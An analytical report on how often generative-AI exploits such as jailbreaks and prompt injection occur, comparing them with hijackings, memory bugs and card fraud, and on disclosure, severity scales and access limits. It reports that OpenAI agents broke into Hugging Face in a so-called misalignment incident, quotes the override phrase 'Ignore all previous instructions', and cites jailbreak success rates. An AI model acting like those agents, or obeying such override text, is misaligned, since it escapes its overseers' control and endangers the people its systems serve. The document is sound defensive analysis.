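Incident databases repeat mistakes in the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies news stories about AI and adds AI-generated summaries. It has two entries for the zero-day attack that Google detected, so anyone adding up the entries would count one attack twice. The entries also describe the attackers differently. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) refers only to hackers, while OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026) attributes the attack to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* identifies the attacker as a prominent cybercrime group.

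Prompt injections on the open web are easier to count, because a program can search public pages for hidden instructions, such as those in the 18 scientific preprints that Rescorla mentions. But the program finds only the kinds of wording it looks for, and it misses injections in private email, like EchoLeak's. The count also doesn't show whether any model followed the instructions.

Nobody can count the jailbreaks that researchers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explain that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for weapon-related jailbreaks under non-disclosure agreements, and that Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Each company also grades severity by its own rules. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, Grok's developer, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions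 for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

### Has any exploit been catastrophic?

None of these cases is known to have met the first section's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The ShinyHunters thefts were large, but they were spread over many victims, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the damage. It also gives no estimate for a network of fake dating apps, which was likewise spread over many victims. The apps' AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026.

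Boko Haram is the hardest case to rule out. The armed group carries out deadly attacks, and former members say that jailbroken chatbots improved its bombs. If the chatbots' advice contributed materially to one attack with more than 50 casualties, a catastrophic exploit has already happened. The published accounts don't connect AI advice to a particular attack, so we don't know whether it did.

A disaster doesn't count as a catastrophic exploit of generative AI just because someone involved used a chatbot. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California, which did billions of dollars of damage. He had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and to ask about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette, neither of which would help anyone start a fire.

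No outside attacker directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Großmann notes that METR, which investigated the break-in, called it a "misalignment incident". This break-in and other 2026 breaches by laboratories' own agents are therefore evidence about how agents behave when no attacker directs them, and shouldn't be counted as exploits by adaptive adversaries.

### What four quiet years can show

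OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost four years ago. Suppose that catastrophic exploits happen independently at a constant rate of λ per year, and that there have been none so far. The chance of four years without one is

e^(−4λ).

Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives λ ≈ 0.75, so the record can't rule out a rate of one catastrophe every 16 months.

The bound is weak because four years is a short time to wait for a rare event. Four years without a catastrophe would have a 67% chance of happening if catastrophes occurred once a decade on average, and a 96% chance if they occurred once a century. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one about 59% likely. Lowering the upper bound to one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

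The rate also probably varies from year to year. If it does, the record limits only the sum of the four yearly rates, which can't be much more than three. The table gives the resulting upper bounds under three invented patterns.

| How the yearly rate changes | Upper bound for the fourth year | Implied rate for the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Doubles every year | 1.6 | 3.2 |
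| Halves every year | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The same clean record is compatible with three catastrophes next year or with one a decade, depending on the trend we assume. We might expect the rate to rise because more people use the models, more attackers know how to jailbreak them, and the models can do more. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for today's models. The years before 2026 are therefore very weak evidence about that kind of catastrophe, and a single relevant year gives an upper bound of three per year. Better safeguards tend to lower the rate, at least for the models that have them.

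All of this assumes that investigators would recognise a catastrophic exploit. If they recognised the AI system's role only half the time, the constant-rate bound would double to 1.5 a year.

### Why has there been no known catastrophe?

Good safeguards can't explain most of the years without a catastrophic exploit. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's red team still considered most models easy to jailbreak, so an attacker who wanted an answer could usually get one.

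The best explanation for the early years is probably that the models weren't capable enough to give attackers much useful help. Limited capability still mattered in the GTG-1002 campaign, where Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. But this is also the least reassuring explanation, because models are improving quickly, and as they do, safeguards have to prevent the harm that limited capability used to prevent.

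Open-weight models may provide a test, because once one matches today's restricted models, attackers will have the same abilities without a provider's filters. A sharp rise in serious misuse of that model would suggest that safeguards had been holding attackers back. If misuse barely rose, it would seem more likely that a shortage of attackers or obstacles outside the AI system had been limiting it. Researchers would have to look for the harm itself, since no provider monitors the people who run such a model.

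Researchers could test capability separately by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones, and comparing those who have an unrestricted model with those who have only a search engine. If the group with the model did no better, the models would still be too weak to help novices much. If it did far better, a lack of capability could no longer explain the absence of catastrophes.

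There may also be very few people who both want a catastrophe and would use AI to cause one. Analysts and US officials say that terrorist groups tend to adopt technology cautiously, according to a newspaper passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. The think tank CSIS argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI will probably reinforce existing trends, such as violence by lone actors, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism. But some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, so the number isn't zero. AI companies could estimate the number by pooling their records of people who ask for help with such weapons and keep trying after a refusal. Each company alone sees only part of this activity, and may count someone with five accounts as five people.

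An attacker with a capable model still has to build something that works. The Yemeni cell had guidance software and a rocket, but its test seems to have failed. Police and court files could show how often this happens. If failed plotters usually had correct instructions from a model but couldn't get the materials, or gave themselves away while buying them, then barriers outside the AI system stopped them. If they never got usable instructions, then safeguards or the model's limited capability stopped them, and investigators should be able to tell which from the chat logs.

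The public would almost certainly know about a mass-casualty attack but might not learn that AI played a part in it, because security agencies often don't release that information. Investigators could examine the attackers' devices and chat logs after every large attack, whether or not anyone suspected AI, and publish how often they found a jailbreak.

For lesser misuse, comparing two independent searches can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 40 cases, police investigations find 30, and 10 cases are on both lists. Monitoring caught 10 of the 30 cases police found, which suggests that it catches about a third of all cases and that the total is about 120. The two searches together found 60, so they missed about 60 more. The true number would be higher if the best-hidden cases tend to escape both searches, which seems likely when attackers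 adapt.

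## What happened in older technologies that faced attackers

Generative AI has a short history, but people have attacked aircraft, software and payment cards for decades. Some of those attacks became rare, while in other cases the attackers kept up with the defenses or found easier targets.

### Crashes and hijackings

Commercial aviation is the usual example of engineering making disasters rare. Around 1970, airliners had several fatal accidents per million flights, and today they have well under one. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators make airlines correct it on every similar aircraft. When planes repeatedly flew into mountains, engineers fitted an alarm that warns of rising ground, and it keeps working because terrain doesn't adapt to the alarm as an attacker could.

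Hijackers do adapt, so their record is a better comparison. They seized or tried to seize more than 100 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. In January 1973, the United States began screening every passenger for weapons, and in February Cuba, a favourite destination, agreed to return or punish hijackers. Attempts fell from about 30 in 1972 to almost none in 1973, though it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed. In 1980, some hijackers got past the metal detectors with bottles of petrol.

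Hijackings of American airliners were rare by 11 September 2001, when men with small knives took over four planes and killed nearly 3,000 people. Most earlier hijackers had wanted a ransom or a flight somewhere, so nobody could tell from the low number of hijackings how much harm one could do. After the attacks, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers can't force open. Nobody has repeated the 2001 attacks, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

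### Memory bugs in Android

The best evidence that engineering can make a computer attack rare comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. A memory-safety bug, such as a buffer overflow, lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. The programming languages C and C++ allow these bugs, but the compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause them. Around 2019, Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages.

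Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company's site. The number rose slightly in 2023, but Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on a count of 27 by September. These bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

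If these counts and percentages cover the same security bulletins, the number of other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. The total still fell by about half. Google considers memory-safety bugs more severe than others and more likely to be exploited, so the risk probably fell by more than the total.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, because people gradually find and fix the bugs in code that nobody changes. Google models the share of bugs that survive for t years as

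e^(−t/L),

where L is a bug's average lifetime. With L at 2.5 years, half the bugs are gone after about 21 months, and five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer per line than new code.

This explains why patching alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose programmers add 100 bugs a year and bugs last 2.5 years on average. The backlog settles at 250. If the company finds bugs twice as fast, the backlog falls to 125 and stays there. If programmers instead stop adding bugs, the original 250 shrink to about 34 after five years and about 5 after ten.

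Rust doesn't prevent every memory error. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. In 2025, Google found a buffer overflow in one such block before any public release. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the overflow could have let an attacker run code remotely, but that Android's memory allocator would have made it harmless by surrounding the data with memory pages that crash the program when accessed.

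That is the only potential memory-safety vulnerability Google has found in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, a rate of 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 per million. A rate based on one bug is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is younger, so more bugs may turn up. Still, if the unsafe blocks had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they would contain about 200, based on Vander Stoep's figures.

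Developers also had reason to switch to Rust because it made their own work easier. Google's programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and they spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code.

### A complete fix that programmers don't always use

Parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's input separate from a database command, have been available as a complete fix for SQL injection for more than 20 years. Yet attackers still commonly used SQL injection and the similar command injection to break into companies' web-facing appliances in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks on previously unpatched flaws.

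Programmers have to use the safe method every time. If a program contains 2,000 database queries and programmers write 99.9% of them safely, two are still vulnerable, and an attacker needs only one. Android's programmers can make similar mistakes, but in ordinary Rust the program won't compile until they correct them. Google says that building safety into programming tools this way has also been remarkably successful against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers plant code in web pages.

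### Attackers who moved elsewhere

Progress against particular bugs hasn't reduced the number of new exploits. Google counts zero-days, which it defines as vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Charrier and colleagues give 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The yearly count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, above its earlier level. Counts for past years rise as investigators discover old attacks. Google's previous report, summarised in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), gave 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, so the figure for 2025 will probably rise too.

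But attackers have changed their targets. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, while business software and appliances reached a record 48%. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. The attacks that escaped a browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious web pages, went through the underlying operating system or hardware.

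The count can also stay steady while defenses improve, because some attacks on phones now chain together three or more vulnerabilities to do what once took fewer, and each one adds to the total. Longer chains make the attacks more expensive, but customers can buy them from commercial surveillance companies, which sell spyware. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

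Ransomware gangs adapted to good backups. They used to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, but backups made the key less valuable. From about 2019, many gangs also stole the files and threatened to publish them, which backups can't prevent. In 2025, extortionists using the name CL0P emailed executives claiming to have stolen data from their companies' Oracle business software. They had exploited at least one zero-day weeks before a patch existed. Charrier and colleagues mention only two zero-days in attacks that led to ransomware that year, so even a sharp fall in zero-days might barely affect the gangs. The gangs' overall success is hard to track because many victims pay quietly.

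Payment-card fraud is closer to a stalemate. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, puts worldwide losses at 6.81 cents per $100 of card volume in 2022 and 6.58 cents in 2023. Mammoth Times (2026) gives 6.43 cents for 2024 and a forecast of small further declines over the next ten years. In dollars, losses hardly changed, from $33.45 billion in 2022 to the Nilson Report's $33.41 billion in 2024. Europe's figures, which also cover bank transfers, are too heavily rounded to show whether the fraud rate held steady. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that losses rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024 while fraud stayed at about 0.002% of payment value, but the rate could have risen by half without changing that rounded figure.

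These averages hide large differences. Chips make cards hard to copy for use in shops, but a thief shopping online may need only the card's details. According to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, online purchases from overseas merchants make up 3% of Australian card spending but 52% of card fraud. The fraud rate on these purchases is about 14 times the rate for domestic online purchases, though both rates have been falling. So the defences work where banks and merchants can apply them.

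### Does fixing bugs use them up?

Companies spend a great deal on finding vulnerabilities, partly in the hope of leaving fewer for attackers. Rescorla questioned this two decades before his report on AI. In Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the comparison starts with a researcher who finds a bug that nobody else knows about. Publishing it with a patch lets criminals attack everyone who is slow to install the patch, at a cost of C_pub. Staying silent costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same bug. In that case, the cost is C_pub plus C_priv, the damage done before others notice. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

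p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub,

where p is the chance that a criminal rediscovers the bug. If secret attacks would do $25 million of damage and public ones $100 million, p has to be above 80%.

If software contains an almost endless supply of bugs, two people will rarely find the same one, and p will be tiny. Rescorla found that the data couldn't rule this out. If the supply is running low, people should find fewer bugs in a given program over time, but the rate might have stayed constant for years.

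Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested whether vulnerabilities become depleted over time in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. They followed 15 versions over 7.5 years. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the first version studied, and they found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which these were reported fell over time. In a note added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment says that depletion starts later and is slower than his first analysis predicted.

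Later research mostly supports them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Counts of fixes are an imperfect measure, though. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of fixes at Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rose and fell with the number of people making them, so a drop in fixes may mean fewer bugs or fewer people working on them.

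AI systems then began searching Firefox for vulnerabilities. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Shortly before, an older Claude model had led to fixes for 22. The earlier decline in Firefox's vulnerabilities therefore partly reflected what people could find with the tools they had, and was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities were left.

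Mozilla is nonetheless optimistic. It has seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argues that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now find them all. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) is more doubtful, because an automated search that finds nothing may have missed a bug, and next year's models may find bugs that this year's miss. He also cites a study in which AI models wrote vulnerable code 9.8% to 42.1% of the time. Programmers who rely on such models may add new bugs as fast as others remove old ones.

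Rescorla accepts that Mozilla may eventually be right, but expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term. Mozilla had early access to Mythos, but most developers will get such tools at about the same time as attackers. He notes that people using AI are already sending software maintainers duplicate reports of the same bugs. These duplicates mean that p is rising, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing bugs under his earlier formula.

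It is unclear whether fixing jailbreaks depletes them in the same way. OpenBSD became safer while 61% of its code stayed the same throughout the study. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a repair trained into one model may not carry over to the next. Filters can stay in place when the model changes, so repairs to them may last longer.

### When attacks became rare

Four conditions seem to explain most of the difference between these cases. Defenders did best when they had a clear boundary to enforce, their fix removed a whole class of flaw, nearly everyone adopted the fix quickly, and attackers had few profitable alternatives.

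| Case | Clear boundary | What the fix removed | Who adopted it | What attackers could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings after 1973 | Weapons at the gate | Most guns, but not every weapon | All US airlines at once | Carry something the screening missed |
| Android memory bugs | Which memory a program may use | Nearly the whole class, in new code | One company, over several years | Use other bugs or attack other products |
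| SQL injection | Commands and data | The whole class | Each programmer separately | Look for systems without the fix |
| Card fraud | A valid chip in a shop | Most copying of cards | Countries at different speeds | Buy online |

Android shows that a defender can succeed without meeting all four conditions, though this success was narrower than making harmful attacks rare everywhere. Android's developers took years to adopt Rust, and attackers still had other targets, but memory bugs in Android itself became much rarer.

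For prompt injection, designers can create the boundary between code and data outside the model, as CaMeL does by separating the program from untrusted text. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, similarly argue from memory bugs that defenders can't win an arms race where code and data have no clear boundary, but may avoid one by building a different environment. Patching particular phrases can also be slow. The instruction "Ignore all previous instructions" defeated the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

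This history makes the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues of prompt injection to buffer overflows less reassuring than it sounds. An internet worm exploited a buffer overflow in 1988, and memory-safety bugs, the class that includes buffer overflows, still made up roughly 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025. Google concluded that decades of patching, extra protections and automated bug-hunting had helped but left too much risk. The steep decline in Android's memory-safety bugs came from a move to memory-safe programming languages. If prompt injection follows the same pattern, layers of filters will make it harder, but it will become rare only where designers stop giving untrusted text any control over the agent.

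Adopting CaMeL will probably be harder than adopting Rust was, because Rust saved Google's programmers time, whereas CaMeL's policies stop an agent from completing many of its tasks. A company that sells a general-purpose agent has a strong reason to wait for a defense that blocks fewer tasks. In ordinary software, AI may make it easier to replace unsafe code. Rescorla mentions that programmers used Anthropic's Fable model to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust in less than two weeks. But he warns that people struggle to review so much new code, so it is still unclear whether such rewrites improve security.

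Jailbreaks resemble the successful cases even less. Airports can ban guns because passengers rarely need one on board, but chemists and programmers have good reasons to ask questions that would also help an attacker, so no simple rule separates legitimate requests from attacks. A classifier can block one family of disguises for harmful requests, but attackers may find another. They can also switch to less protected or open-weight models.

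Switching does not always work as well for the attacker, though. A card thief who moves online still gets money, but someone who can't jailbreak the best model and turns to a weaker one may get instructions that don't work. In that case, the safeguard has prevented harm even though the person kept trying. Its value shrinks as the alternatives improve.

### When one success is too many

Banks can tolerate losing six cents per $100 because each theft is small and they can spread the losses across all their customers. Nobody can spread the harm of a mass-casualty attack that way. One catastrophic exploit a year would be a disaster, even though a yearly count that stays between 60 and 100 may look stable for zero-days.

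Aviation also became safer partly by learning from crashes. AI developers can't rely on studying mass-casualty exploits after they happen, so they would have to learn from near misses and tests. But attackers may keep their best methods secret until they use them.

Engineers sometimes get close to perfection when the consequences of failure justify the effort. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line program on which NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line. It had about 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or four in total. Ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, so a program of the same length would have 6,000 to 20,000. But NASA was guarding mainly against accidents, and an attacker might need only one of the four bugs.

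## What rules, disclosure and access limits have changed

NASA could pay for near-perfect code because it controlled the whole project. Nobody has that control over generative AI, so governments, developers and outside researchers are trying rules, reporting schemes and limits on access. There is good evidence that these measures change what developers do, but much less that they make harmful attacks rarer, partly because most of the measures date from 2026.

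### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government put export controls on both. According to Tom's Hardware, the order barred all foreign nationals from accessing them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

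The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

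The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong".

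The order put pressure on Anthropic, which in under three weeks built the classifier, promised the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, and began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks (Fortune, 2026). It then opened a channel where anyone can report a hacking jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), though its programme for weapon-related jailbreaks still requires one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since weapon-related jailbreaks are no less dangerous.

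It's much less clear that the order lowered the risk. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model, while defenders around the world lost a useful tool for more than two weeks. Restricting access by nationality also doesn't stop American criminals. But officials couldn't know at first how much the jailbreak would let attackers do, and the tests come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

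A month later, FAR.AI announced it had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no similar order seems to have followed. Not issuing one may have been reasonable if those models were less capable at hacking. But officials had no agreed measure of severity, so they couldn't compare the cases consistently.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic soon published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the forum framework's four criteria, each graded from 0 to 3.

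| Criterion | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

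Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and discovery measure how likely people are to use it. The forum adds these two parts to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits the other grades, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new doesn't matter on this scale, however easy it is to use.

Suppose researchers spend a great deal to find a jailbreak that gets a model to discover unknown software flaws or write malware as well as it could with no safeguards. The jailbreak works only if an expert steers the model. Its four grades are 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 6 out of 12. If someone then posts a version online that a novice can run, all four grades become 3 and the total rises to 12. A year later, a free model may be able to do the same work without a jailbreak. The capability gain would then be 0, and the jailbreak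 would drop to the bottom of the scale even though it works as well as before.

Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today.

Adding grades makes some sense because Anthropic intends each level of its scale to be several times as serious as the one below. If each point stood for a threefold increase in risk, adding points would multiply the risks, and going from 6 to 12 would mean 3^6, or 729, times the risk. A grade of 0 would then mean "no increase" rather than "no risk", so a useless jailbreak needs a separate rule. Anthropic stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if there is no capability gain. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, and assessors may assign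 a higher one, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Based on Anthropic's account of the tests, the Amazon technique would probably have been rated CJS-0, so a shared scale might have prevented the suspension. Such a scale also makes it easier for developers to play down an embarrassing report.

The moving baseline also means that a jailbreak's grade can fall while the overall danger rises, because the grade measures how much that one jailbreak adds to the danger. If two equally capable models both have a jailbreak, each developer could point to the other's model and claim that its own model's jailbreak adds nothing, although attackers are far better off than if both models were secure.

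Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for a jailbreak scale from CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that security teams use to rate software flaws. It cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A newer system, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can give the same protection for an eighth of the effort. A jailbreak scale may also need to include whether attackers are using the technique and what the jailbroken system can reach. The same jailbreak matters much more on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot.

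Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would rather see an independent standards group run it. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework covers only hacking, so there is still no shared scale for jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons.

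### Telling the developer

A severity scale is only useful if people can report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it points users to the reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they found nowhere to describe the method behind a jailbreak and no promise that anyone would act on a report.

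Researchers also take a legal risk, since trying to extract harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks.

Developers may have legal reasons to ignore reports, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them for negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but later backed away from it. Such a limit might make developers less afraid to acknowledge reports, but it would also leave them bearing even less of the harm.

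Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. Researchers could also warn governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness. The proposal also calls for developers to publish their grading rules and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals.

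A longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade it, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how long each takes to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process, but developers don't have to respond.

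Nobody seems to have measured whether better disclosure reduces misuse, but there is good reason to expect that it does. In Rescorla's old formula, publishing a flaw is harmful because patching is slow. A provider that runs its own model doesn't have this problem, because one update protects all its users. If researchers report a jailbreak privately and the provider fixes it before anyone publishes it, they prevent most of that harm. Reporting is then worthwhile even if an attacker had only a small chance of finding the same jailbreak.

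The main danger is theft, because a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models. Attackers could also pose as researchers, as the GTG-1002 spies did with Claude. Identity checks would help against impostors, but the clearinghouse would still need very good security.

### When attackers choose another model

Strong safeguards at one developer may simply send attackers to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what happens after a refusal as a race. The attacker tries one model after another until they give up, attract attention or find one that breaks. If they don't care which model they use, the cost they face is

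C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ),

where C₁ to Cₙ are the costs of breaking each model that is good enough for their purpose.

FAR.AI's average costs were $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If all four models are good enough, making Claude ten times harder to break leaves the attacker's cost at $58. Bringing Grok up to Claude's standard raises it to only $278. It goes above $14,200 only when Gemini improves too, and only if no other model will do. For a task that needs Claude or GPT, on the other hand, the attacker already faces the higher cost. A developer's safeguards therefore protect the public most when its model is well ahead of the others. (An attacker who searches less randomly may pay less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.)

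Some attackers switch to other AI systems. The biology platform that Anthropic banned began sending prompts to more permissive models, and former Boko Haram members named six AI products. But we can't tell from these accounts how many people gave up after a refusal, so they don't show that switching cancels out the benefit of strong safeguards.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that leading developers already use, and suggests that governments could refuse to buy AI products that fall short. That would make the least protected products from companies that want government contracts harder to exploit, but it wouldn't affect models that people can download.

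### Open-weight models and the value of delay

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly. They then tried three jailbreaks on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One, which had been circulating on social media since an earlier DeepSeek model, took about 15 minutes of effort and worked every time without changes. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes and worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

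The researchers attacked DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could add filters or block the old jailbreak. DeepSeek can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded.

Later tests also found open-weight models generally more vulnerable. Gray Swan measured how often prompt injection succeeded against various models within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

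Displacement works differently in prompt injection, because the victim rather than the attacker chooses the model. A company can protect itself by picking a more resistant model or limiting its agent's permissions, whatever other companies do, but an attacker can still look for companies that did neither.

The newest closed models can also be jailbroken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

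By most estimates, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months to a year, depending on the test. For a particular task there may be no gap. For example, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, matched everything the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

The usual argument for restricting abilities, even if they all become freely available within a year, is that defenders can use the delay to prepare. Mozilla has already used Mythos to fix bugs in Firefox, so an open-weight model that matches Mythos six months later won't find those bugs in an up-to-date copy. This argument is weaker for biology, because the human body can't be patched like software, and six months is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a new pathogen.

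### Limiting who can use the strongest functions

Project Glasswing gives defenders the most capable version first to try to use this delay. Such a plan fails if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without filters. While developing Astra, OpenAI encrypted the weights more strongly, isolated its testing environments and paused work that didn't meet the new rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These controls protect against theft and misbehaviour by the model, but not against customers who use jailbreaks.

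Everyone else gets a model that refuses much of this work. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
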